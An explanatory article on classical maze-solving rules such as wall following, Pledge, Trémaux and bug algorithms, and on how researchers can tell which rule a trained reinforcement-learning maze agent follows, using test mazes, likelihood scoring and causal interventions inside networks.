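# Do trained maze-solving agents use wall following or other classical rules, and how can one tell?

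## Mazes, the classical rules for solving them, and trained policies

A maze-solving rule is a fixed procedure for getting from one place in a maze to another. The best known is to keep one hand on the wall and follow it. Other rules involve leaving marks at junctions, counting turns, or shading out the dead ends on a plan of the maze. Mathematicians have worked out which mazes each rule can solve and how long it can take. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to move through mazes. Nobody writes down the procedure such a network follows, so there is no comparable proof of which mazes it can solve or how long it will take.

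In a typical case, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues trained an agent, a program that chooses its own moves, for about 350 million steps in small grid mazes, rewarding it for reaching a goal. The agent could see only part of the maze at any moment. It solved most of the new mazes they placed it in. They also tested it in mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than its training mazes.

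The agent could be following the wall, building some kind of map as it goes, or using a habit it learned that happens to work in this kind of maze. To tell these apart, we first need to know what the classical rules do, what an agent must see and remember to use them, and where they fail.

### Mazes as graphs

In *The game of labyrinths*, a chapter from 1882, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas reduced a maze to points for the junctions and lines for the alleys, with every place reachable from any other. König (1936), in *The labyrinth problem*, put the same idea in its modern form by defining a maze as a finite connected graph. The width and bends of the alleys make no difference.

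For an agent on a grid, it is easier to represent each free cell as a point and link two points when the agent can step directly between their cells. *Exploring Grid Polygons Online* (Icking, Klein and colleagues, 2005) uses this representation. We write n for the number of free cells. A junction is a cell with more than one way onward, not counting the way back.

A perfect maze has no loops, and exactly one route joins any two places. As a graph, it is a tree. A tree with n cells has exactly n − 1 passages between neighbouring cells, because one can build it from a single cell by adding one passage with each new cell.

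Mazes can have two kinds of loop. A corridor that rejoins itself encloses a piece of wall that touches no other wall. Such a piece is often called an island. An open room also contains loops, because four free cells in a square form one with no wall inside it. The two kinds cause different problems for a wall follower.

### The wall follower

On a grid, the left-hand form of the rule goes like this at every cell:

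1. If the cell to the left is open, turn left and step into it.
2. If not, and the cell ahead is open, step forward.
3. If not, and the cell to the right is open, turn right and step into it.
4. If all three are blocked, turn round and step back.

The right-hand form swaps left and right. The agent needs to see the cells around it and know its heading, the direction it faces. It does not need to know where it is, where it has been or where the goal is, as long as it recognises the goal on arrival.

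Wall following works in a perfect maze because the maze has no loops, so an agent that turns into a side branch can leave it only by the passage it came in by. Following the left wall takes the agent around the inside of the branch and back to the junction, where the next opening on its left is the junction's next passage. It therefore takes the passages of a junction in order, and goes back the way it first came only after finishing all the others. It never crosses a passage twice in the same direction, so in a maze with n cells and n − 1 passages, it needs at most 2(n − 1) moves to visit every cell and return to the start.

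Icking and colleagues get the same number by counting cells. Their robot explores by depth-first search, going as deep into a branch as possible before backing out, and it chooses branches by the left-hand rule. It moves forward into each cell except the start once and backs out of it once, which takes 2n − 2 steps in total. The robot records which cells it has explored, but in a perfect maze the wall follower takes the same path without a record.

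A wall follower usually reaches the goal before it completes the circuit. Suppose the start and goal are both dead ends, and the direct route between them is d moves long. Let L be the number of cells in branches to the left of that route and R the number in branches to the right. A left-hand follower explores all the left branches and none of the right ones, so it takes d + 2L moves, and a right-hand follower takes d + 2R. Since d + L + R = n − 1, the two walks add up to 2(n − 1) moves. In a maze of 100 cells with d = 20, L = 60 and R = 19, the left-hand follower takes 140 moves and the right-hand follower 58, while the shortest route takes 20.

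The bound also applies to those 51 by 51 mazes. If corridors and walls alternate in the usual way, such a maze has 1,249 free tiles, and a full circuit takes 2,496 moves. Even if every quarter-turn counts as a separate step, the total stays below 5,000, and Parker-Holder and colleagues allowed their agents more than 5,000 steps. A plain wall follower could therefore have solved every maze of this kind in time, so a high success rate on them doesn't rule out wall following.

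Wall following is well known to miss parts of some mazes with detached hedges. The English puzzle writer Henry Dudeney explained this in 1917, in a chapter now online as BookofProofs' *Mazes and How to Thread Them*. If the hedge has no detached parts, a walker who keeps a hand on it will pass through the whole maze. The maze at Hampton Court has two detached islands of hedge, so a walker who follows the outer hedge misses part of it. At Hatfield House, three detached hedges surround the centre, so the rule never leads the walker there, though it still leads back to the entrance.

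Wall following can fail if the walker's hand is on an island, a section of wall not connected to the outer wall, because the walker circles it. Dudeney did this in a small maze on Caldy Island in Wales. He assumed a turning was a blind alley, crossed to the opposite hedge to save time, and went round and round. He realised this only when he dropped a piece of paper and came across it again.

Wall following reaches the goal if and only if the wall the agent starts following belongs to the same connected piece of wall that borders the goal. *Fast algorithm for centralized multi-agent maze exploration* (Crnković, Ivić and Zovko, 2023) lists a perfect maze as a requirement, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the rule also works in mazes with islands if the entrance and exit are both on the outer wall. A goal in the middle of an open room touches no wall, so a wall follower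 can miss it even in a maze without islands.

An agent with no memory has hardly any alternative to wall following. Czyzowicz, Dobrev and colleagues (2009), in *More efficient periodic traversal in anonymous undirected graphs*, consider an agent that knows, at each junction, only how many passages there are and which one it came in by. They state that any such agent able to explore all graphs is equivalent, up to a renumbering of the passages, to one that keeps its right hand on the wall. This holds even if the agent is only required to explore all stars, where a star is a single junction whose passages are all dead ends.

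This is because an agent in the star returns from each dead end by the same passage and must choose the next passage based only on the one it just left. To visit every passage, its choices must form a single cycle through all of them. At a junction of three passages, the only two such cycles are the left-hand rule and the right-hand rule. The result does not cover an agent that has more information, such as a view of the distant goal or a compass reading, and many trained agents do have more.

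### Rules for a walker in a maze with loops

The Pledge algorithm adds a turn count to wall following. The agent picks a direction and walks straight until it hits a wall. It then follows the wall with one hand, adding one to the count for each quarter-turn right and subtracting one for each quarter-turn left, including the turn it made on hitting the wall. When the count returns to zero, the agent leaves the wall and continues in the original direction.

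The agent has to track its total turns because its compass heading alone doesn't show when to leave the wall. After four net right turns, it faces its original direction again, but the total is four, so it has to keep following the wall. If it left at that point, it could walk out of a hook-shaped wall, run straight back into it, and repeat this forever.

According to Klein and Kamphans (2011), in *Pledge's Algorithm*, the method gets a robot out of any planar labyrinth. *The Pledge Algorithm Reconsidered under Errors in Sensors and Motion* adds that the proof assumes exact movement and exact measurement of turns. A wheeled robot may not meet these assumptions, but an agent making quarter-turns on a grid does. A larger limitation is that the guarantee only covers getting out. According to McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation*,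 the agent has no information about where its target is and can miss one that lies in a wide open space.

Trémaux's algorithm can find a goal anywhere, at the price of marking the maze. Trémaux was a telegraph engineer, and Lucas published the method on his behalf. The walker marks the end of each passage on entering and leaving it, and follows these rules:

- At a junction not visited before, take any other passage.
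- At a dead end, or on reaching an already visited junction by a new passage, turn back.
- On reaching a visited junction by a passage already walked, take an unwalked passage if there is one, and otherwise a passage walked only once.

The walker covers every passage exactly once in each direction and finishes at the start. This holds for any connected maze, with or without islands. König notes that it also holds for catacombs, where tunnels cross over and under one another.

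The easiest proof that Trémaux's rules cover the whole maze uses a simpler rule from 1895. Tarry, in *The labyrinth problem*, forbids the walker to use a passage twice in the same direction, or to leave a junction by the passage that first led there while any other choice remains. At every junction except the start, each exit follows an entry, so a walker who has just come in always has an unused way out. The walk can therefore end only at the start, when the walker has used all the passages there in both directions. One of those passages first led to the second junction discovered. The walker has gone back along it, which the rule permits only after leaving by all the others, so every passage at the second junction has also been used in both directions. The same argument then applies to the third junction, and so on. Behrend, in *Commentary on maze algorithms*, completes the proof by showing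 that every walk by Trémaux's rules also obeys Tarry's.

A Trémaux walker who always prefers the leftmost unwalked passage moves differently from a left-hand wall follower only in a maze with loops. Lucas observed that turning back at a visited junction amounts to cutting the passage at that point, and that the cuts leave a tree. A perfect maze has no loops, so there is nothing to cut, and the two walkers make exactly the same moves.

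The "bug" rule, which comes from robotics, is for an agent that knows where the goal is but not what is in between. In the basic form described in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), the agent faces the goal, goes straight towards it, and follows any wall it hits round to the other side. The hard part, according to the paper, is deciding whether to go left or right.

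There is also the matter of when to let go of the wall. The obvious answer is to leave as soon as the way towards the goal is clear, but McGuire and colleagues recount that Lumelsky and Stepanov, who pioneered these methods in the 1980s, already knew of layouts where this never reaches the goal. Their two repairs both use a little memory:

- Bug1 walks round the whole obstacle, notes the point nearest the goal, and returns there before leaving. LaValle (2020), in a textbook on planning, shows that it follows the edge of each obstacle at most one and a half times.
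- Bug2 imagines a straight line from start to goal and leaves the wall only on that line, at a point closer to the goal than where it last left a wall. Without the remembered distance it could cycle for ever.

Both reach the goal whenever a route exists. How long Bug2 may take is less clear from the literature than it should be. McGuire and colleagues give a maximum of D plus the summed perimeters of the obstacles, where D is the straight-line distance from start to goal. LaValle (2020), in *The Bug2 strategy*, gives

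D + ½ (c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … ),

where pᵢ is the perimeter of obstacle i and cᵢ is the number of times that obstacle crosses the line. The two formulas agree if each obstacle crosses the line twice. A long, winding wall can cross it many times, and mazes are full of long, winding walls, so LaValle's bound is the one to use here.

Czyzowicz and colleagues cite a proof by Budach that no finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can explore all graphs. But LaValle (2020), in *Algorithms for maze searching*, explains a method by Blum and Kozen that can search flat grid mazes with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the number of tiles.

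Their robot follows walls and tracks two things: how far north it is of its starting point, and the balance of its right and left turns. From these it can identify one corner on every island, the westernmost of the southernmost corners. It then behaves as if a thin wall ran south from that corner to the next piece of wall. With these imaginary walls, no islands remain, and following the wall takes the robot round every obstacle in a single closed loop. Added zigzags cover the open floor. Many strategies are therefore possible between plain wall following and using a map, and a trained network could use any of them.

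### Rules for a maze seen from above

A solver with a plan of the whole maze can work out the route before anyone moves. Dead-end filling does this by turning into wall every free cell that has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the goal. This may create new dead ends, so the step is repeated until none are left. Dudeney did the same with a pencil on a plan of the Hatfield House maze, shading each blind alley from its closed end back to the fork.

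Dead-end filling leaves only the route from start to goal in a perfect maze. If the maze has loops, it leaves every possible route, and the solver still has to choose among them. It may also leave some useless corridors, because a side passage that ends in a loop has no dead end where filling could start.

Breadth-first search is the standard example of shortest-path search, which is any procedure that compares routes over a map and returns a shortest one. It numbers the start 0, the start's free neighbours 1, their unnumbered neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the goal. It then traces a route back from the goal, moving each time to a neighbouring cell whose number is one lower. Because the numbers spread outwards in order of distance, this route is a shortest one, whether or not the maze has loops.

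| Rule | What the solver must see | What it must remember | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall follower | Openings to the left, ahead and right | Its heading | Reaches any goal in a perfect maze within 2(n − 1) moves; may circle for ever if the goal borders another piece of wall |
| Pledge | Nearby walls and its own turns | A running total of turns | A way out of any flat maze that has one; may miss a goal inside |
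| Trémaux | The passages at each junction and the marks on them | Nothing beyond the marks, if it can leave them in the maze | Reaches any goal in any connected maze, using no passage more than twice |
| Bug, simplest form | Nearby walls and the direction of the goal | Which side the wall is on | Nothing; may circle for ever |
| Bug1 and Bug2 | Nearby walls and its position relative to the goal | A point on the wall (Bug1), or a line and a distance (Bug2) | Reaches the goal if a route exists, possibly by a long way round |
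| Dead-end filling | The whole maze | Which cells it has filled | Leaves only the route in a perfect maze; leaves every route if there are loops |
| Breadth-first search | The whole maze | A number for each cell reached | A shortest route in any maze |

### Trained policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes to collect more of it. Training produces a policy, the network's mapping from what the agent observes, and remembers if it has memory, to its next action. The designers choose the reward but don't specify what rule the agent should follow. For example, Wijmans and colleagues rewarded their agents for getting closer to a target and for reaching it, but not for following walls or building maps.

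A policy's observations limit which rules it could be running. Under full observation, the policy receives the entire maze at every step, often as an image, so dead-end filling and breadth-first search are both possible. Under partial observation, it receives only part of the maze, such as the few tiles in front of the agent, and must either use a walker's rule, such as wall following, or build a map from what it has seen.

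The other limit on a policy is its memory. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. A recurrent policy has an internal state that serves as memory, which the network updates at every step. Parker-Holder and colleagues used a common recurrent design called long short-term memory (LSTM), as did Wijmans and colleagues.

Even a wall follower can need a little memory if turning and stepping are separate actions. When an agent with a first-person view reaches a crossroads and turns left, it faces the passage it should take, but the passage it came from is now an opening on its left. An agent that arrived at the crossroads already facing that way would have exactly the same view, but should turn left. A memoryless policy has to treat the two alike, so it cannot follow the rule at that crossroads. Remembering one bit, whether the last action was a turn, is enough to fix this.

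## Test mazes on which the rules behave differently

A policy that solves every perfect maze could be following a wall, exploring like Trémaux's walker, or searching for the shortest route, because all three always succeed in such mazes. Turning at random can also do well. In *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory*, Tsybina, Antonova and colleagues (2026) ran several classical rules on the same 1,000 tasks in grid mazes of 10 by 10 cells. At a wall density of 60%, a left-hand wall follower reached the goal in 96.5% of the tasks, while a "random mouse", which picks its turns at random and goes back only when it has no other move, reached it in 99.9%.

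Route lengths are more informative, but often not enough to tell the rules apart. In those mazes the median route was 53 moves for the random mouse and 27 for the wall follower, but 29 for Trémaux's rules and 30 for Tarry's. A single short route is even less informative. *On-Line Searching With Quagents*, a student project by Glaser, Aldridge and O'Neill (2006), compared a right-hand wall follower with a search that kept improving its estimates of the distance to the goal. In a 10 by 10 maze the wall follower took 121 steps and the search took 35. A random walker averaged 177 steps over ten trials, but two of those trials took only 30 and 34 steps.

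The agents in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) learned to take near-shortest routes through random mazes, but the paper warns that this alone does not mean they understood direction, distance or the layout of obstacles. Identifying a policy's rule requires mazes in which the candidate rules produce different moves.

### A T-maze and its mirror image

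One test maze is a T-maze with a stem of 3 moves, a dead end 10 moves deep on the left, and the goal 4 moves along the right arm. A left-hand follower climbs the stem, walks to the end of the left arm and back, and then goes to the goal, which takes 3 + 10 + 10 + 4 = 27 moves. A right-hand follower and a shortest-path search both take 3 + 4 = 7 moves.

This maze alone can't distinguish the right-hand rule from search. In its mirror image, the left-hand follower takes 7 moves, the right-hand follower takes 27, and the search still takes 7, so testing an agent on both mazes distinguishes all three.

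Swapping the start and the goal works as well as mirroring the maze, because a wall follower coming the other way has the dead end on its other side. In *Understanding Humans' Strategies in Maze Solving*, Zhao and Marquez (2013) had people steer a cursor through mazes on a screen. Each person solved a maze twice, the second time with the maze unchanged, with its start and goal swapped, or with the maze rotated by half a turn while the start and goal stayed at the same places on the screen.

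Since the start and goal were in opposite corners, the exchanged maze and the rotated maze required the same left and right turns. A wall follower would therefore behave the same way in both, but people explored most with their eyes in the rotated maze, and even on the correct path they were slower than on their first attempt. They had apparently remembered the route as it looked on the screen.

A plain T-maze doesn't separate search from the habit of turning towards the goal, since the goal is on the side where the correct arm begins. Bending the right arm fixes this. Let it run 2 cells to the right, 2 up, and 5 back to the left, so that the goal ends up above and to the left of the junction. The left arm is now a dead end 3 moves deep. An agent that turns towards the goal goes left, into the dead end, while a search goes right. These are the first turns at the junction in all four mazes:

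| Rule | T-maze | Its mirror image | Bent T-maze | Its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand wall follower | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Right-hand wall follower | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Turning towards the goal | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Shortest-path search | Right | Left | Right | Left |

The last row assumes that the agent can see the whole maze or already knows it. An agent that sees only the nearest tiles cannot tell which arm is the dead end. If it guesses, it has a one in four chance of being right in both a T-maze and its mirror image, and that result would look just like search. A researcher therefore needs many such pairs of different shapes, and none of the mazes should come from the policy's training set.

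Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, show why the test mazes have to be new. They varied the starting place, the goal and the map separately. When the map and the goal stayed the same throughout training and testing, their agents took nearly the shortest route, even from random starting places. An agent can do this without a wall-following rule or a search, by learning which way to go from each place in that maze.

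### Islands and added loops

Mazes with islands are a stricter test because they can defeat a wall follower. One example is an open floor of 7 by 7 tiles with a single wall tile in the centre. The goal is directly beside that tile and hidden, so the agent can detect it only by stepping on it. The agent starts with its hand on the outer wall. A wall follower circles the 24 border tiles forever and never comes closer than two moves to the goal, whereas a Trémaux walker finds it.

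A Pledge agent that starts facing the outer wall also circles the border, because each corner adds another right turn to its count, so circling doesn't prove plain wall following. To tell the two apart, one can start the agent beside the central tile and hide the goal on the border. The wall follower then circles through the 8 cells around the tile and never leaves. The Pledge agent turns right at the tile and left round its corner, which returns its count to zero, so it walks away to the border, where it finds the goal.

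The left-hand rule depends on the agent starting with its hand on a wall. In the middle of an open floor, the cell to the left is always free, so the rule, applied literally, makes the agent turn left at every step and circle through four cells. In an open 10 by 10 grid, the wall follower of Tsybina and colleagues reached only 8.7% of its goals. Lapping the border would have taken it past 36 of the 100 cells, so it can't have done that in most trials and was probably circling in the open.

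The walls must also stay fixed during the test. Tsybina and colleagues tested mazes in which a fifth of the walls moved at every step. At a wall density of 20%, the movement raised the wall follower's success rate from 17.7% to 97.1%, presumably by breaking the loops in which it would otherwise get stuck.

Many training environments consist of corridors, so a wide open floor would be unfamiliar to the policy, and a failure there might come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the rule. A ring-shaped corridor is a more familiar test. Suppose the ring is 16 moves round and encloses a block of 3 by 3 tiles. The agent starts at the end of a stem 3 moves long on the outside of the ring, and the goal is in a pocket cut into the inner block. A left-hand follower goes round the ring with its hand on the outer wall, passes the pocket on its right and returns to the end of the stem, repeating these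 22 moves forever. A right-hand follower does the same in the other direction.

Opening one wall between two neighbouring cells also turns a perfect maze into a test, because it always creates exactly one loop. If the opening is a shortcut, an agent that uses search takes it on either side, while a left-hand wall follower takes it only if it is on the left. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an arena with such a shortcut, closed off by a removable pink wall. However, the pink wall is also the main landmark, so removing it might change an agent's behaviour by disorienting it. A gap in an ordinary wall would avoid this problem.

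A maze with a loop can have two routes to the goal, one shorter than the other. Dhiman and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 random maps and then tested them on two simple maps of this kind. In the first, a square ring, the agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time because they set off in whichever direction they were facing. A left-hand or right-hand wall follower would do the same, since a ring has no junctions, so results on this map can't distinguish wall following from a habit of going forward. The second map has a junction where the choice does not depend on the initial heading, and there the agents took the shorter route 42.6% of the time, with a spread of 35.1 percentage points either way.

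Their other measure is the time an agent took to find the goal the first time, divided by its average time on later trips. Whenever an agent reached the goal, the experimenters put it back somewhere in the same maze and left the goal where it was. An agent that remembers where the goal is should score above 1. The agents scored about 1 on unfamiliar maps.

Dhiman and colleagues concluded that the agents were exploring at random and not planning short routes. Their results are good evidence against planning but weaker evidence for random exploration. A wall follower would also score about 1, because it doesn't learn from its first trip. It would also take the shorter of two routes about half the time if that route was on the left as often as on the right. But the training included a small penalty for touching walls, which makes wall hugging less likely.

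Loops and changed starting positions are also useful for testing networks that see the whole maze. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues used both in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) to test a network that seems to fill dead ends.

### Moving the goal

A wall follower ignores the goal until it gets there, so one can test for wall following by running an agent in the same maze twice and moving only the goal between runs.

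Suppose a stem of 3 moves leads to two arms, each 10 moves long, with the goal at the end of one of them. A left-hand follower reaches a goal in the left arm in 13 moves. If the goal is in the right arm, the follower makes the same 13 moves and then needs another 20 to reach the goal. A search takes 13 moves in both cases, and its two routes first differ at the fourth move. An agent using the bug rule also uses the goal's position from the start.

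In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a researcher writing as TurnTrout invited people to guess how one trained network worked before seeing the findings. The network takes the whole maze as input and steers a mouse to a piece of cheese. Its training mazes had no islands. One reader replied that the right-hand rule would work in such mazes, but expected the network to have learned something more sophisticated. To test how much it could plan, the reader proposed a maze with two long branches that both end in the top right, where the cheese always was in training, and suggested moving the cheese from one branch to the other.

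Putting the ends of both branches in the top right was sensible, because a network might have learned to head for the top right and look for cheese only when it gets close. If only one branch ended there, this habit would lead to the correct branch in one version of the maze. With both ends close together, the general direction gives the network little help in choosing the correct branch.

Moving the goal separates policies that use its position from policies that ignore it, but it can't identify a rule within either group. Wall followers, Trémaux walkers and Pledge agents, for example, all ignore the goal's position. The test is also useless if the agent has no information about the goal, because any policy's route will then stay the same until the agent reaches the goal. If the policy chooses its moves probabilistically, two runs can differ by chance, so one has to compare how often the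 agent turns each way over many runs.

Moving the goal in a maze the agent already knows also reveals what it has learned. *Spatial Representations in the Human Brain* distinguishes three kinds of learner. One stores only how good each action has been, and adapts badly when the goal moves. Another stores a full map of which places connect, and can plan a new route. A third stores a successor representation, which predicts the places it will visit next. This learner needs less storage than one with a full map, and adapts better than the first kind.

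### Scoring agreement at junctions

The share of steps on which a policy's route agrees with the left-hand rule can be a very misleading measure of how well the rule fits. In a corridor, any agent that doesn't turn back has only one possible move. If a route of 100 steps contains 8 junctions with two ways on, the other 92 steps are forced. An agent that turns at random at junctions agrees with the rule on all 92 forced steps and at about 4 of the 8 junctions, or about 96% of the time.

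Only the agent's choices at junctions should count when comparing its path with the rule. Over 8 junctions with two ways on, an agent that turns at random has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the rule at all 8 and a 9 in 256 chance of matching it at 7 or more. At a junction with three ways on, the chance of a match is 1 in 3.

These chances assume that the researcher chose the rule in advance. With ten unrelated rules to choose from, the chance that at least one of them fits a random turner at all 8 junctions is about 4%. If the policy always picks the same move in the same situation, repeating a run adds no evidence, because a hundred runs through one maze will all give the same 8 turns.

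The rules being compared also have to lead to different turns at a junction for it to be a useful test. If the left passage is the start of the shortest route, turning left fits both wall following and search. If 4 of the 8 junctions on a route are like this, only the other 4 help to decide between the two rules. It is better to report agreement at those 4 separately than to report only the total.

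Counting visits to cells is a common alternative. *Feature-Based Navigation Strategy Selection in Complex Maze Environments* compares several simple rules with people in 25 mazes, and correlates how often each rule visits each cell with how often people do. The correlation shows whether two walkers spend time in the same places, but not whether they visit them in the same order. For example, if a left-hand and a right-hand follower each make a full circuit of a perfect maze, they walk the same route in opposite directions. Their visit counts match in every cell, so the correlation is perfect.

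A single unexpected turn can take the agent to a different part of the maze from where the rule would lead. One should therefore compare the agent's choice at each junction it reaches with what the rule would do there, given the agent's heading, rather than compare two separate walks. For Trémaux's rules, one also has to work out which marks the agent would have left on the route it took.

### Comparing rules by likelihood

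When there are several candidate rules and none fits perfectly, comparing likelihoods works better than counting agreements. A rule's likelihood is the probability that an agent using it would make the observed turns, which is the product of the probabilities the rule gives to each turn.

A strict wall-following model assigns probability 0 to any turn the rule doesn't require, so a single slip by the agent would rule the model out. To allow for slips, suppose the agent follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random among the k available passages. It then takes the passage the rule requires with probability 1 − ε + ε/k, and each other passage with probability ε/k.

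For example, a policy might face 20 junctions, each with two ways to continue, and agree with the left-hand rule at 17 and with the shortest route at 12. With ε = 0.1, a turn has probability 0.95 under a rule it agrees with and 0.05 under one it doesn't. The left-hand rule agrees at 5 more junctions, and each adds a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The observed turns are therefore 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, times more likely under the left-hand rule than under the shortest-route rule.

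That ratio depends heavily on ε. If we choose the best ε for each rule separately, a turn that agrees with the rule has probability 0.85 under the left-hand rule and 0.6 under search, and the ratio falls to about 150. This is a much fairer comparison, and it still favours the left-hand rule. We should also compare both rules with a random turner, which gives every turn a probability of one half. Even with the best ε for search, the observed turns are only 1.5 times more likely under search than under random turning, so search predicts this policy's turns barely better than chance.

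de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, used likelihoods to compare models of 18 people and 9 rats. The maze was a 10 by 10 grid with removable sections, and the experimenters changed its layout 25 times. The models were the three kinds of learner described above: stored actions, a full map, and a successor representation. The researchers made each model follow the route that the person or rat had actually taken. At every step they converted the model's values for the available moves into probabilities, giving higher-valued moves a higher probability, and recorded the probability of the move that came next.

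The successor representation gave the best fit for both species. For the people, the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio was 538 against the full map and 1,911 against stored actions. These values are very large because they add up many steps, and the successor representation was the best model in only 70% of the people's trials and 60% of the rats'. A likelihood ratio also compares only the models being tested, and none of these three was a wall follower. So de Cothi and colleagues also let the fitted models find their own way through the mazes and compared their routes with those the people and rats took.

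Mixtures of rules are harder to identify. Suppose two policies each follow the left-hand rule 70% of the time. The rest of the time, one turns at random and the other takes the shortest route. If the shortest route goes left at half of the junctions, both policies agree with the left-hand rule at 85% of junctions.

Telling the two policies apart requires splitting the junctions by whether the left passage is also the shortest way. The first policy turns left 85% of the time in both groups. The second always turns left where left is shortest, and 70% of the time where it isn't. A likelihood comparison can make this distinction automatically, as long as the mixture is among the candidates.

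An agent may also use one rule for a while and then change to another. *Stochastic characterization of navigation strategies in an automated variant of the Barnes maze* reports this in mice looking for the right door. They tended to keep to one strategy for about six segments of a path, and a substantial number of trials were longer than that and included a switch. A single label for each trial would miss the switch. The same problem can arise with the turning rules that researchers have fitted to mice in a labyrinth.

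Maggi, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution*, deal with switching by giving recent choices more weight. For each rule they keep two totals, s for choices that fit the rule and f for choices that don't. At every new choice they multiply both totals by a number γ, usually 0.9, and then add 1 to the total that applies. If they assume nothing about the rule beforehand, their best estimate of how often the subject's choices fit it is

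s / (s + f).

With γ = 0.9, the two totals never add up to more than 10, so old choices soon stop mattering. In simulations, the method detected a sudden switch of rule within 10 choices. With γ = 1, which keeps every past choice at full weight, it needed as many choices after the switch as the subject had spent on the first rule. A γ well below 0.9 detects switches even faster, but the estimate then fluctuates whenever the subject uses a rule unreliably.

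The true rule may also be missing from the list, and Maggi and colleagues worked out what the wrong rules would then score. If each choice has n options and no rule scores above 1 − 1/n, the true rule is missing. At two-way junctions that threshold is one half. A rule that scores well above the threshold may still match the agent's behaviour only partly. For example, the rule "switch sides every time" scored about 0.75 for a simulated subject that switched sides after every loss. In mazes, turning towards the goal and taking the shortest route often lead to the same turn, so either rule can easily score high for an agent that uses the other.

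Random action choice is easier to handle in a trained network than in an animal, because the network outputs a probability for each action, so one can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many runs. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a study of the network that steers a mouse to cheese, draws them as an arrow in each free cell of the maze. The arrows show where one action is much more probable than the others and where the probabilities are nearly even.

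Always taking the most probable action removes the randomness, but it also changes the policy. An agent that sometimes makes a random move can escape from a loop that would otherwise trap it.

### What a policy without memory or a heading cannot do

One can rule out wall following for some policies without running a test. A wall follower that enters a dead-end corridor passes through the middle of it twice, moving inwards the first time and outwards the second. A memoryless policy that sees the whole maze from above, with its own position marked by a plain dot, gets exactly the same image on both visits. It must therefore produce the same action, or the same action probabilities, both times, so it can't be following the wall.

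Choosing at random hardly helps. Let p be the probability that the policy steps inwards at some cell in the corridor. Walking straight in and straight out requires one step inwards and one outwards at that cell, which has a probability of at most p(1 − p), and so at most ¼. A dead end 10 moves deep has 9 such cells, since the last cell has only one exit. The chance of walking it as a wall follower would is therefore at most (¼)⁹, or 1 in 262,144.

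If the policy always takes its most probable action, it will do what it did before whenever it returns to a cell, and so loop forever. It can therefore reach the goal only by a route that visits no cell twice. A perfect maze has only one such route, so whenever the policy solves a perfect maze, it has taken the shortest route. The route doesn't show whether the network found it by filling dead ends, by a breadth-first search, or by some shortcut that works on these mazes.

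The argument assumes that the policy has no information about its heading, and this assumption is easy to violate by mistake. If the agent is drawn with a visible front, or its picture flips when it changes direction, the image reveals its heading. An input that includes the last few images also reveals it. The agents of Dhiman and colleagues received their previous action as an input, which helps to distinguish entering a corridor from leaving it. An agent with a first-person view sees different things when it enters and leaves a corridor, and a recurrent policy can remember which way it was going. Tsybina and colleagues had to give their wall follower a stored heading, because it could observe only its position and the moves open to it.

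The argument also holds only if the wall follower walks some passage in both directions. On the open floor with one central tile, a wall follower always goes round the border the same way, so each border cell needs only one action, and a memoryless policy without a heading could circle there for ever. In a perfect maze, a wall follower has to walk back out of every wrong branch it enters.

The network in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* has no memory and receives the whole maze as an image. If the image doesn't show which way the mouse is facing, one set of action probabilities per cell fully describes the network's behavior in a given maze. A wall follower would need two sets for each cell along a dead-end corridor, one for the way in and one for the way out.

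## Looking inside the network for a rule

In a perfect maze, a left-hand wall follower and a Trémaux walker who prefers the leftmost passage make exactly the same moves, so we can't tell them apart by their routes. But only the Trémaux walker has to keep track of which passages it has already used. Researchers can read every number inside a trained network and change those numbers while it runs, so they can look for this difference directly.

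### What it means to implement a rule

Someone who says that a network follows the left-hand rule could be making any of three claims:

- The policy makes the same moves as the rule in the mazes tested.
- The network computes the quantities the rule uses, such as whether there is an opening on the left.
- Those quantities cause the network's actions in the way the rule requires.

Only the causal claim, which concerns what the agent would do if a quantity had a different value, justifies saying that the network implements the rule. Matching moves are not enough, as the Trémaux walker shows, because two rules that agree on every move can still respond differently to such a change. Computing the right quantities isn't enough either. A policy that plans shortest routes also needs information about the walls, so its activity may well show whether the left side is open, even though it doesn't favor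 left turns.

The theory of causal abstraction gives a way to test whether a network uses a particular rule. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we think it first computes x + y and then adds z. We pick a part of the network that might hold x + y, run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and replace that part's activity with its activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the part holds x + y, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If such swaps give the predicted output for every pair of inputs, both for this part and for the part that holds z, the network adds the numbers in this way.

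Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) scores a partial match by the percentage of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

One could record the agent's activity at an opening on the left, then paste the part that seems to represent "left is open" into the agent when it is halfway along a corridor. A left-hand follower should then turn left, towards a blank wall. Only swaps that should change the action are informative. Suppose the left side is open at one step in five, and the agent turns left at exactly those steps. Two steps chosen at random differ in whether the left is open only 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the agent's action would still match the prediction 68% of the time even if the pasted part had no effect on it.

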